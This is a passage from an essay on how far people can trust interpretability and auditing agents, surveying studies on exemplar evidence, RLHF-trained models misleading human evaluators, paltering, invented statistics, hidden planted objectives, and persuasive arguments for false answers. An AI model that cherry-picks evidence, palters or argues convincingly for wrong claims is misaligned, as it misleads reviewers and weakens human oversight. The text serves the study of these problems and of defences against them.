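The clearest example is Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The team gave it 31 of the circuits with the same information but no prescribed procedure. It described the whole task correctly 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. It intervened on a component in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Its descriptions of individual components were less accurate than HyVE's, but a reviewer who checked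 only whether the overall description was correct could not have told whether the agent had investigated the circuit or guessed.

HyVE keeps its last hypothesis as a "tentative" description after three failed attempts, and after five failed attempts to run code it must draw a conclusion from whatever it has. A tentative description looks much like a confirmed one if the human reviewer can't see which experiments failed or were left incomplete, and Khan and colleagues recommend keeping those experiments visible.

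The final test of HyVE used a real model, Llama-3-8B, and a circuit of 10 components in it that adds three numbers. The original paper on this circuit appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the language models that HyVE ran on. Three people rated each description, and the majority rating was final.

| Backbone | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
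| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the highest description score on the artificial circuits but by far the worst result here. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's output pointed towards the answer, even though removing the component would have made little difference. The result shows that a good benchmark score can fail to carry over to a real model, but ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the backbones.

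### Agents that audit behaviour

Some agents study what a language model does without explaining its components. An auditing agent looks for unexpected or unwanted behaviour, then gives reviewers the transcripts that show it and an explanation of the cause. In Petri, an open-source tool from 2025, a language model acts as the auditor. It leads the model under study through long conversations in safety-relevant scenarios, writing the user's messages and inventing the results of any tools the model calls.

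The auditor's choices shape the evidence even more than MAIA's did, because the auditor writes the situation as well as the input. A transcript in which a model helps an employee avoid a safety review shows that the model can do this, but not how often it does or which part of the conversation caused it.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pipeline named CHIVE to answer those two questions. It samples 30 responses to a prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads them and flags any odd behaviour. An agent then tries different edits to the prompt one at a time, samples 30 new responses for each, and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. Before the experiments begin, the pipeline fixes one yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and a separate model answers it for every response, so the agent can't change the definition partway through to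 suit its theory.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B claimed that a function called randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model. This test is the language-model equivalent of adding and removing a bow tie, but it has the advantage of giving the agent a rate from 30 samples instead of a single activation.

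Karvonen and colleagues call the resulting explanations "often compelling" but think that many are partly wrong or miss important causes, so they rely only on the measured effect of each edit. For each investigation, a language model picked up to four experiments, two that revealed the most about the cause and two that ruled out a plausible alternative. For Gemma, the pipeline narrowed these to 1,637 claims about concrete causes. A second agent then reran each edit from a short description, and 1,433 of the results were reproduced. Removing edits that another model had flagged for changing more than one thing at once left 1,294, so about one in five of the selected experiments failed one of the two checks. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share that failed was 20% on ordinary conversations and 17% on Petri's.

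Language models did all of this checking. A person might have rejected more, or noticed other problems, such as a question that defined the behaviour badly. The figures also cover only behaviour that passed the pipeline's filter, which skips anything that occurs in fewer than 30% of responses because rare behaviour is hard to measure with 30 samples. This is a serious gap for a safety audit, since the pipeline would never investigate a password leak that happened once in a hundred conversations. More samples would narrow the gap but take more compute.

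The team's paper shows four investigations and discloses that the team picked them by hand. The team also published 20 that it chose at random, a small step that other developers could easily copy.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers often test auditing agents with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret objective, and count how often an agent finds it. Because they know the flaw in advance, they avoid the problem of doubtful labels. They can also measure whether a tool helps by comparing agents with and without it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, tools that read a model's activations have clearly helped agents in several of these games.

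However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave traces unrelated to the conversation. In one game, where a model has to keep a word secret, a successful strategy is to look for concepts that are active in the model just before it answers but don't appear in the prompt. That strategy would not have helped with the randomNum error, whose cause was in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that results in these games depend heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw.

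*Pando* (2026) trains a model to answer yes or no according to a random decision tree over 10 named fields, then scores agents on how well they predict the model's answers to new inputs. An agent can't guess a random rule from general knowledge, and it can't pass by writing a description that merely sounds right. The test is less realistic as a result, because a small decision tree is unlike the hidden behaviors most people worry about in language models.

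### Tools that read activations gave no gain

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on their set of natural behaviours. All three had done well on planted flaws. One is a sparse autoencoder with a ready-made description for each feature. The other two are language models trained on activations. The activation oracle answers questions about activations, and the natural-language autoencoder writes a description of each one. All four researchers had helped to develop the oracle, and three had worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

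In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 reads a transcript and a claim, such as that renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. It estimates the probability that the claim is true. True claims come from edits that changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false ones from edits that changed it by 15 or less. Some agents could also call one of the tools up to five times.

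None of the tools helped the agents tell true claims from false ones. The team scored each agent by the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one. Across every setting they tried on the 1,294 Gemma claims, the tools changed this score by between -0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, which didn't help either.

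The agents used the tools, but the gains and losses cancelled out. A tool sometimes revealed something useful, such as an answer the model had memorised, but in other cases it missed the relevant information or misled the agent. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never linked them. Among claims whose edits did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. An agent or a person reading the outputs still had to guess whether one caused the other.

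Barez and colleagues cite this study for the finding that current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains, but the study supports a narrower claim. It tested only tools that read activations. It excluded patching and steering because they change a model's internals, which comes close to running the experiment that the agent is supposed to predict. Patching is the main causal tool of the circuit agents described above. The study also tested behaviours whose causes lie in the prompt, where an agent with only the transcript already has most of what it needs. Tools that read activations might still help with a cause that leaves no trace in the text, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for those harder cases. I think they are right, because there is little reason to trust a tool to find hidden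 causes when it can't identify visible ones.

Asking the model to explain itself was not much better. The team trained two models on thousands of CHIVE explanations of their own behaviour. The resulting explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do, but misled strong ones because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

Even when a tool's explanation is correct, the tool may not have been needed to come up with it. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which predate that work, and asked for five guesses. In every case, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses at least 6 times out of 10. For a model that had silently ignored a wrong result from a calculator, both named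 the cause on the first guess every time. Some researchers argue that the tools are most valuable for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of, but in these cases guessing often produced the right cause without the tool, and researchers still needed a way to tell which guess was right.

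## How well people judge from examples chosen for them

A person often has to decide which of an agent's guesses is right by looking at examples the agent chose. The human studies described so far don't show how well people do this. The judges who compared MAIA's descriptions with MILAN's were also shown the true concept, and the crowd workers in San Diego labelled images that the researchers had sampled by a fixed rule. No published experiment appears to have shown people an agent's description with the evidence the agent picked for it and asked whether they believed the description.

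One earlier test, in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), came fairly close. Crowd workers saw the 10 images that most activated a unit, together with four descriptions. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each description fitted most of the images, then chose the best one. Like a reviewer, they worked from descriptions and images, but they only had to judge whether the words fitted the images, so a description that was too narrow could still earn a 5.

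In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. The people used the agent's record of its reasoning and actions. The difficulties they faced included assumptions built into the agent's work and their own changing ideas of what counts as correct. But they were checking answers to questions, not claims about a neural network.

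A direct test would not be hard to set up. Rott Shaham and colleagues already have 85 synthetic neurons with known concepts, and MAIA's descriptions of them. Researchers could give some reviewers the evidence MAIA chose and others a random sample from the same log, then count how often each group accepts right and wrong descriptions. Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from experiments on what people learn from exemplars and on how explanations affect people checking an AI's answers.

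### What people learn from exemplars

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well example images help people predict a unit's response. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. They then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activates the unit strongly. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

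Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs as exemplars and 82% of the time with synthetic ones. With no exemplars, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A program makes synthetic exemplars by adjusting an image's pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. These are different from MAIA's prompted images. The team had meant the photographs to be only a baseline and was surprised that participants did better with them than with the synthetic exemplars.

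Confidence and accuracy rose together in this experiment. When participants answered correctly, they were more often highly confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster. So the added confidence people get from exemplars can be justified.

Accuracy also depended on the number and kind of exemplars, rising from 73% with a single strongly activating photograph to 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. A reviewer of MAIA's work sees both kinds of image only if the agent collects both and keeps them.

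Familiarity with neural networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the units were random or ones that other researchers had singled out as easy to interpret. That is mildly reassuring about the choice of units in published examples, but the team didn't test what happens when someone chooses the images for one unit to suit a description.

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance possible. As in the crowd test of MAIA's descriptions, the wrong answer is easy to rule out, so someone who believed that the bow-tie unit responds to chins would still choose correctly.

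### Predicting what matters in the picture

To tell whether a unit responds to the tie or the chin, a person has to know which part of the image causes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether 323 crowd workers could identify that part. The team took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, one with a plain square over the spot that mattered most to the unit's response and one with the square over a spot that mattered least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

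Participants were right 60% of the time without exemplars and 66% to 68% of the time with exemplars of any kind. A person who ignored the unit and always picked the copy with the photograph's main object still visible would have scored 63%. The two researchers who designed the experiment also took it, and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants.

In one condition, the team blurred everything in the exemplars except the patch that mattered most, much like the darkened images in MAIA's log. Participants who saw these exemplars could see exactly where the unit had responded, but they were no better at predicting what would matter in a new photograph than those who saw whole, unmarked exemplars.

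This is a good argument for letting agents make before-and-after pairs, as MAIA did with the bow tie. Such pairs might help reviewers predict a unit's behaviour, but these experiments didn't include any.

### Exemplars from the extremes teach people about the extremes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easier task on 767 units from nine image networks, with more than 1,900 crowd workers. People were right about 80% of the time when the exemplars were photographs. Larger and newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

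The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The exemplars stayed the same, but the photographs people had to judge now came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. These photographs still activated the unit strongly, since only about 500 in a collection of 50,000 would score higher. But accuracy fell steeply, and with synthetic exemplars it fell almost to chance.

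The team checked whether units do something different at lower activations, which would make the harder task unfair. Activations tapered off smoothly with a single peak, so there was no sign of a separate group of milder images. The units people understood best on the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood best on the harder task.

A reviewer who looks at the top 15 exemplars and feels sure what the unit does may well be right about those images, but that confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right about lower-ranked ones. MAIA's own descriptions also seem to be weakest for the lower-ranked images.

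### When the evidence argues for the answer

Unlike a set of exemplars, an agent's report contains a claim and reasons to believe it. Experiments on AI-generated answers are a better guide to how people respond to such reports, although none of these experiments concerns neural networks.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that a language model had extracted from three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false ones that the team had prompted the model to write. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked closest to the answer, and the last saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

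The bottom two rows of the table are calculated from the others. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

$$\frac{\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} + 0.3}{0.6}$$

and the share of right answers they accepted follows in the same way.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
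| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The people who read an explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those who had the article, and they were just as confident. Overall accuracy still didn't differ significantly among the three groups, because most of the answers were right and the explanation group accepted nearly all of those.

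If the AI were wrong more often, say half the time, and people still accepted right answers as often as before and wrong answers as often as before, the groups with the article or the paragraphs would be right 82% of the time, and the explanation group 69%. An accepted answer would be right 78% of the time in the article group, 81% in the paragraph group and only 62% in the explanation group. These figures are rough, because people would probably become more suspicious if they noticed so many errors. But interpretability agents do make many errors, and if half of an agent's claims were wrong, a reviewer's approval after reading only the agent's case might raise the chance that a claim is right from 50% to only about 62%.

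The study's instructions may have exaggerated the effect. They told the explanation group that "a different AI will check the answer", but the team had prompted that model to justify the answer. (It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway, and the team kept those explanations.) People have good reason to trust what they think is an independent check. A reviewer can make the same mistake with an agent's report by assuming that experiments the agent ran after settling on a description were attempts to disprove it.

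The effect also depended on the question. The type of evidence made no difference to accuracy for simple facts, such as a place, but explanations lowered accuracy when the answer listed or summarised several things. A description of a unit generalises over many images, so it is probably closer to a summary than to a place name.

People shown the paragraphs judged fairly well, even though the paragraphs had also been selected. The search algorithm picked them by their similarity to the answer, even when the answer was wrong, but they were the article's own words, and people could see where the answer didn't match them. If anything, this group was too strict, rejecting about one right answer in six.

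### People who could not check the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who mostly couldn't find the truth by reading, whereas the participants in the previous study sometimes could. They were high-school graduates, split into five groups of 25. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

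| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The AI's reasoning as it worked | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

The team's figures only partly support its conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so people did learn something from it. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but of right answers by far more. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the team calls false trust, was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation.

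People did best when they saw arguments both for and against the answer, accepting fewer wrong answers and more right ones. This is promising but not yet established, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, which gives each rate a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance, and so could the rise to 58.0% with a one-sided argument.

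People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When participants said the AI's reasoning had helped them see how it reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They also gave the most "helpful" ratings to the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards and so couldn't show how the AI had reached its answer.

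Knowing the subject helped participants more than any explanation did. Without an explanation, they judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly on problems they said they already knew the answer to, and 46.7% on problems they said they couldn't solve. None of the explanations raised accuracy above 59% on the problems they said they couldn't solve.

Palod and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which showing people a model's confidence adjusted their trust but did not improve their decisions. The confidence score that *AnyBottle*'s agent attaches to its descriptions may therefore not help reviewers make better decisions either.

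There is little evidence on how well people notice when a report misleads them without containing anything false. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a small study in which people checked claims in data-driven articles with the help of AI tools. Participants were almost always right about claims that the researchers had verified. They got 15 of 29 verdicts on misleading claims right and marked most of the others as verified. The automatic checker got 12 right. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and the researchers themselves decided which verdicts were right. Still, the results suggest that misleading claims are considerably harder to judge than accurate ones, and that an automatic checker may have the same difficulty as people.

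### Reviewers who knew the question

The people in these experiments were mostly members of the public who had a few seconds or minutes for each decision. By contrast, the graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had spent months on the questions they were judging. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the research questions from two papers that were not yet public, gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the result. The agents had six days, \$3,000 of model credits and access to graphics processors.

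The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Several of their objections concerned the agents' choice of evidence. One agent wrote about teaching language models different character traits, and its reviewer, David Africa, complained that the main traits "appear hand-picked" and that the results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. The other agent looked for a signal inside a model that would show when its input data had changed. It tried a few, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal exists. Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap" and a kind of proof by example.

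Nguyen's objection would apply to any report in which an agent treats an untested possibility as ruled out. He could see the gap because he knew which other signals were worth trying, something he could hardly have learned from the agent's paper.

Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. So an agent can report everything it did and still produce hand-picked evidence, if it made poor choices about what to do.

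The AI reviewers that the agents consulted had already raised many of the same problems, and one described the chosen traits as "the friendliest possible case". But they listed these problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The human experts were better at deciding which flaws were fatal. For someone reviewing a unit, that might mean knowing which missing experiment would overturn the description and which would only refine it.

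This is still limited evidence that experts can resist a convincing case. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were also co-authors of the study that reported their verdicts. Both papers were bad and badly written, so neither made a convincing case. Africa found the one he graded "dense and heavily hedged". The test also included no good paper, so it can't show whether the graders would have accepted one.

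The reviews also took days each, so the team could study only two papers. Expert reviewers with less time are much less consistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### What carries over to interpretability reviewers

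Experiments on exemplars, using the kind of unit that MAIA describes, provide good evidence that people can learn from a few photographs to recognise what activates a unit most. People learn much less about which part of the picture activates the unit, and even less about images that activate it only moderately. The exemplars in all of these studies were chosen by a fixed rule, so the results apply better to the 15 photographs that an agent starts with than to the ones it decides to show.

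The evidence for the opposite worry, that people don't correct for how someone chose the examples, is more indirect. None of the exemplar experiments slanted the images towards a false description, so they can't show whether people would correct for that. The sharp fall in accuracy on milder images isn't proof either, because the exemplars didn't contain the information needed to judge them. A person who corrected properly would still get many of those images wrong, but would be less sure of the answers.

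The best evidence that people fail to adjust for one-sided evidence is the study by Irons and colleagues. The group given one-sided evidence missed far more errors than the others but was just as confident. Participants read written arguments and had no stake in the result. Nobody has measured whether a picture with a measured activation persuades people more than an argument, because it looks like data, or less, because a reviewer can examine it.

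In the exemplar experiments, people who knew how these networks work did no better, or only slightly better, than people who didn't, so interpretability researchers' training may not protect them much. Knowledge of the particular question did help, both in the exam problems and in the two research papers. Reviewers rarely have that knowledge about a unit, since people run agents to examine units that nobody has studied before.

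## What happens when evidence is shaped to convince

A reviewer who knows little about a unit has to rely on the agent's evidence, which can look better than it is even when no one intends to mislead. The agent's search may favour examples that support its hypothesis, and training may reward a model for output that people approve of, whether or not it is correct. Someone may also mislead the reviewer deliberately.

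Selective search arises because agents like MAIA choose the hypotheses, write the test images and decide what to log. One example is the FIND agent that left the train out of its write-up, although the low score for "train" stayed in the transcript and nothing in that run suggests an aim to mislead. A few published runs can't show how common this is, or whether agents favour supportive examples more than human experimenters do. But a reviewer who has time to read the full log can often find the counterexample, or at least notice that an obvious test is missing. Training agents on approval is a bigger worry because it could make their errors harder to find.

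### Models trained on human approval

Developers often refine language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If raters tend to miss certain errors, outputs with those errors can score as well as correct ones.

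*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, using small language models and two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a stated problem.

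The team trained the reading model with two reward models. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments. The other was general and came from ChatbotArena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This roughly imitated human checking, since people checking programs in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

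The team then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output.

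| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. In the task-specific reading setting, people judged the trained model's outputs less accurately than chance. Lower effort doesn't explain this, because people used the full three minutes per question for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs.

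Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' comments to find out what had misled them. The trained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and sometimes with real fragments of the passage that happened to fit, which made the error hard to spot even for people who checked the quotation. Its programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first. In one published comparison, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but the trained model passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, down from 58.3% before training.

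An interpretability agent with the same habits would be hard to review. It could choose real exemplars to support a wrong description, much as a real quotation can be chosen to support a wrong answer. The evaluators' simple tests are like the checks a hurried reviewer might think to try, such as pictures of bow ties on necks.

The team also tried to detect the misleading programs by reading the model's activations. Their detector worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than guessing on their own model. A detector that catches planted deception may therefore miss errors that arise unintentionally during training. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with tools that had worked on planted flaws.

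### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the training code for the reading task and found that it cut the passages very short. They used GPT-4o to check what remained, and estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer had enough text to determine the answer. The reward models never saw the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so the main way left to raise its score is to argue more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

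They then gave the full passages to the model and the general reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result depended partly on the missing text and partly on the choice of model or prompt.

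Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They report that Wen's team defended the limits as realistic, because human raters often can't check a long text either. But Wen's team didn't mention these limits in the original paper, and they matter a great deal to its claim that misleading behaviour emerges from standard training. Chandna's team still considers the risk plausible, and accepts that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

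The critique does not undermine the finding that people accepted many more wrong outputs after training, but the training was less typical than it appeared.

The flawed setup also resembles a situation that an interpretability agent could face. A reviewer who reads only an agent's report, much like a reward model without the passage, lacks the information needed to check the claim. For some units, the agent may not be able to find the right description either. In the early layers of ResNet-152, for example, neither MAIA nor the experts wrote descriptions that predicted much. An agent trained on approval for units like these could hardly raise its score by being right more often. The corrected experiment suggests that the same training might make the agent more accurate on units it could work out, if reviewers could check its answers. Chandna and colleagues simultaneously changed what each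 model could see, so their results don't show whether it matters more that the agent can find the answer or that the reviewer can check it.

### Claims about what the model was never told

Later work found a similar effect in models that had access to the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small language models, tuned with RLHF to satisfy users, in a simulated shop. A shopper wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant had private information about the cheapest product, which showed that it had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't mention the feature. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the shopper.

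These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed the feature was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the assistant's answers disclosed this in 62.3% of cases before training and 9.7% after. Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs, and concluded that training had made it less committed to reporting the facts without making it more confused about them.

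The missing-information case is the most relevant to interpretability. An agent that never tested a scarf is like the assistant with no information about the feature, and the honest answer from either is that the information is missing. A reviewer who wants a usable description might well prefer a confident answer, as the shopper presumably does. Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from users, who want something from the model, and feedback from paid annotators. A reviewer could resemble either group, depending on whether their job is to find errors or to get through a queue of units.

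Liang and colleagues also report that RLHF led to more paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. In their example, an assistant describes a fund with strong past returns and high risks but mentions only the returns. An interpretability agent does something very similar if every activation it reports is real but it leaves out the ones that don't fit its explanation. This evidence is weaker than the figures in the table, though, because the human raters barely agreed on which answers were misleading in ways like this, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

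### Has anyone trained an interpretability agent on approval?

No interpretability agent is known to have been trained on reviewers' approval. MAIA, SAIA, OpenMAIA and the circuit agents all run on general-purpose language models, and their published designs steer these models with written instructions and tools rather than a reward for approval. The RLHF results are therefore a warning about what could happen if an agent were trained that way, but they don't explain the errors that today's agents make. MAIA's instructions are a simpler explanation for its hasty conclusion from one underwater image.

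However, the objection covers only training on reviewers' verdicts. Wen and colleagues call RLHF the most popular method for refining a language model after its initial training, so an agent's underlying model has probably learned from people's approval on other tasks. It is unclear whether habits from that training affect which exemplars the agent shows. The circuit agent claimed "high accuracy across diverse prompts" without giving an accuracy figure. Training on approval might encourage such claims, but we can't tell from one sentence where the habit came from.

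Developers can also select for approval without training a model, by trying several prompts and backbones and keeping the combination that writes the most convincing reports. This applies a weak form of the same pressure. MILAN is not an agent, but it has a related bias because its score rewards descriptions that people are likely to write.

The objection would be much weaker if a company recorded which descriptions its reviewers accepted and trained an agent on the results. This would not be hard, because the reviewers would already be judging the descriptions.

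### When someone intends to mislead

The developer of the model under study could try to mislead the reviewer, for example through feature visualisations, the synthetic exemplars that Borowski and colleagues compared with photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations display patterns unrelated to how its units respond to photographs. In the paper's examples, a unit that responds to photographs of feathers has a visualisation of a doughnut, and other units display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7% in one demonstration and didn't change in another, so a reviewer couldn't detect the manipulation from the accuracy score.

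Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator, but add that such a scenario may rarely be plausible. They use the demonstration mainly to show that a visualisation may not reflect a unit's normal behaviour. They then found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks process visualisations and photographs along largely different paths. A synthetic exemplar can therefore mislead a reviewer even if everyone involved is honest. They also proved that a visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only if the reviewer already knows a lot about the network, which makes the guarantee much less useful.

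Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, also manipulated image networks to change how people would interpret their units. They targeted methods that find the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, whether by selecting them from a dataset or by optimising an image. Including dataset selection makes the problem more relevant to MAIA, which doesn't use optimised visualisations but often starts with the photographs that activate a unit most.

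In this kind of attack, the agent could be honest. It would get misleading exemplars from a doctored network and describe them accurately, so a reviewer who read the whole log would find nothing wrong with the agent's work. Photographs with moderate activations, or before-and-after pairs, might still reveal that the exemplars are misleading, because the network has to behave normally on ordinary images to keep its accuracy.

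The description itself could also be deceptive, as a 2025 demonstration showed that language models can write misleading feature descriptions that score well.

### Arguing for true and false answers

Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how people respond when a model argues for something false. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted in real time with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Those who chatted knew that their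 partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not be helpful.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid people | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than people in both directions, and the difference was larger when it argued for the wrong answer. Relative to working alone, its honest arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1. If these effects stayed the same whatever the mix of honest and deceptive arguments, a persuader that was right a share *p* of the time would break even when

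$$12.2\,p = 15.1\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.55$$

Below that, people would be better off without its help. This rough calculation shows why the accuracy of an agent's descriptions matters more as its reports become more convincing.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 8.3 points when it argued for right ones. Its advantage over human persuaders was significant only for wrong answers, and the human persuaders came from the first experiment, so this comparison wasn't randomized.

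The quiz takers became more resistant as the quiz went on. Claude's advantage over human persuaders began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, mainly because people followed its wrong arguments less often. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its later advice, with the rate falling from 72.6% to 60.5%. This is mildly encouraging, but the resistance depends on knowing enough to recognize a wrong argument at least once.

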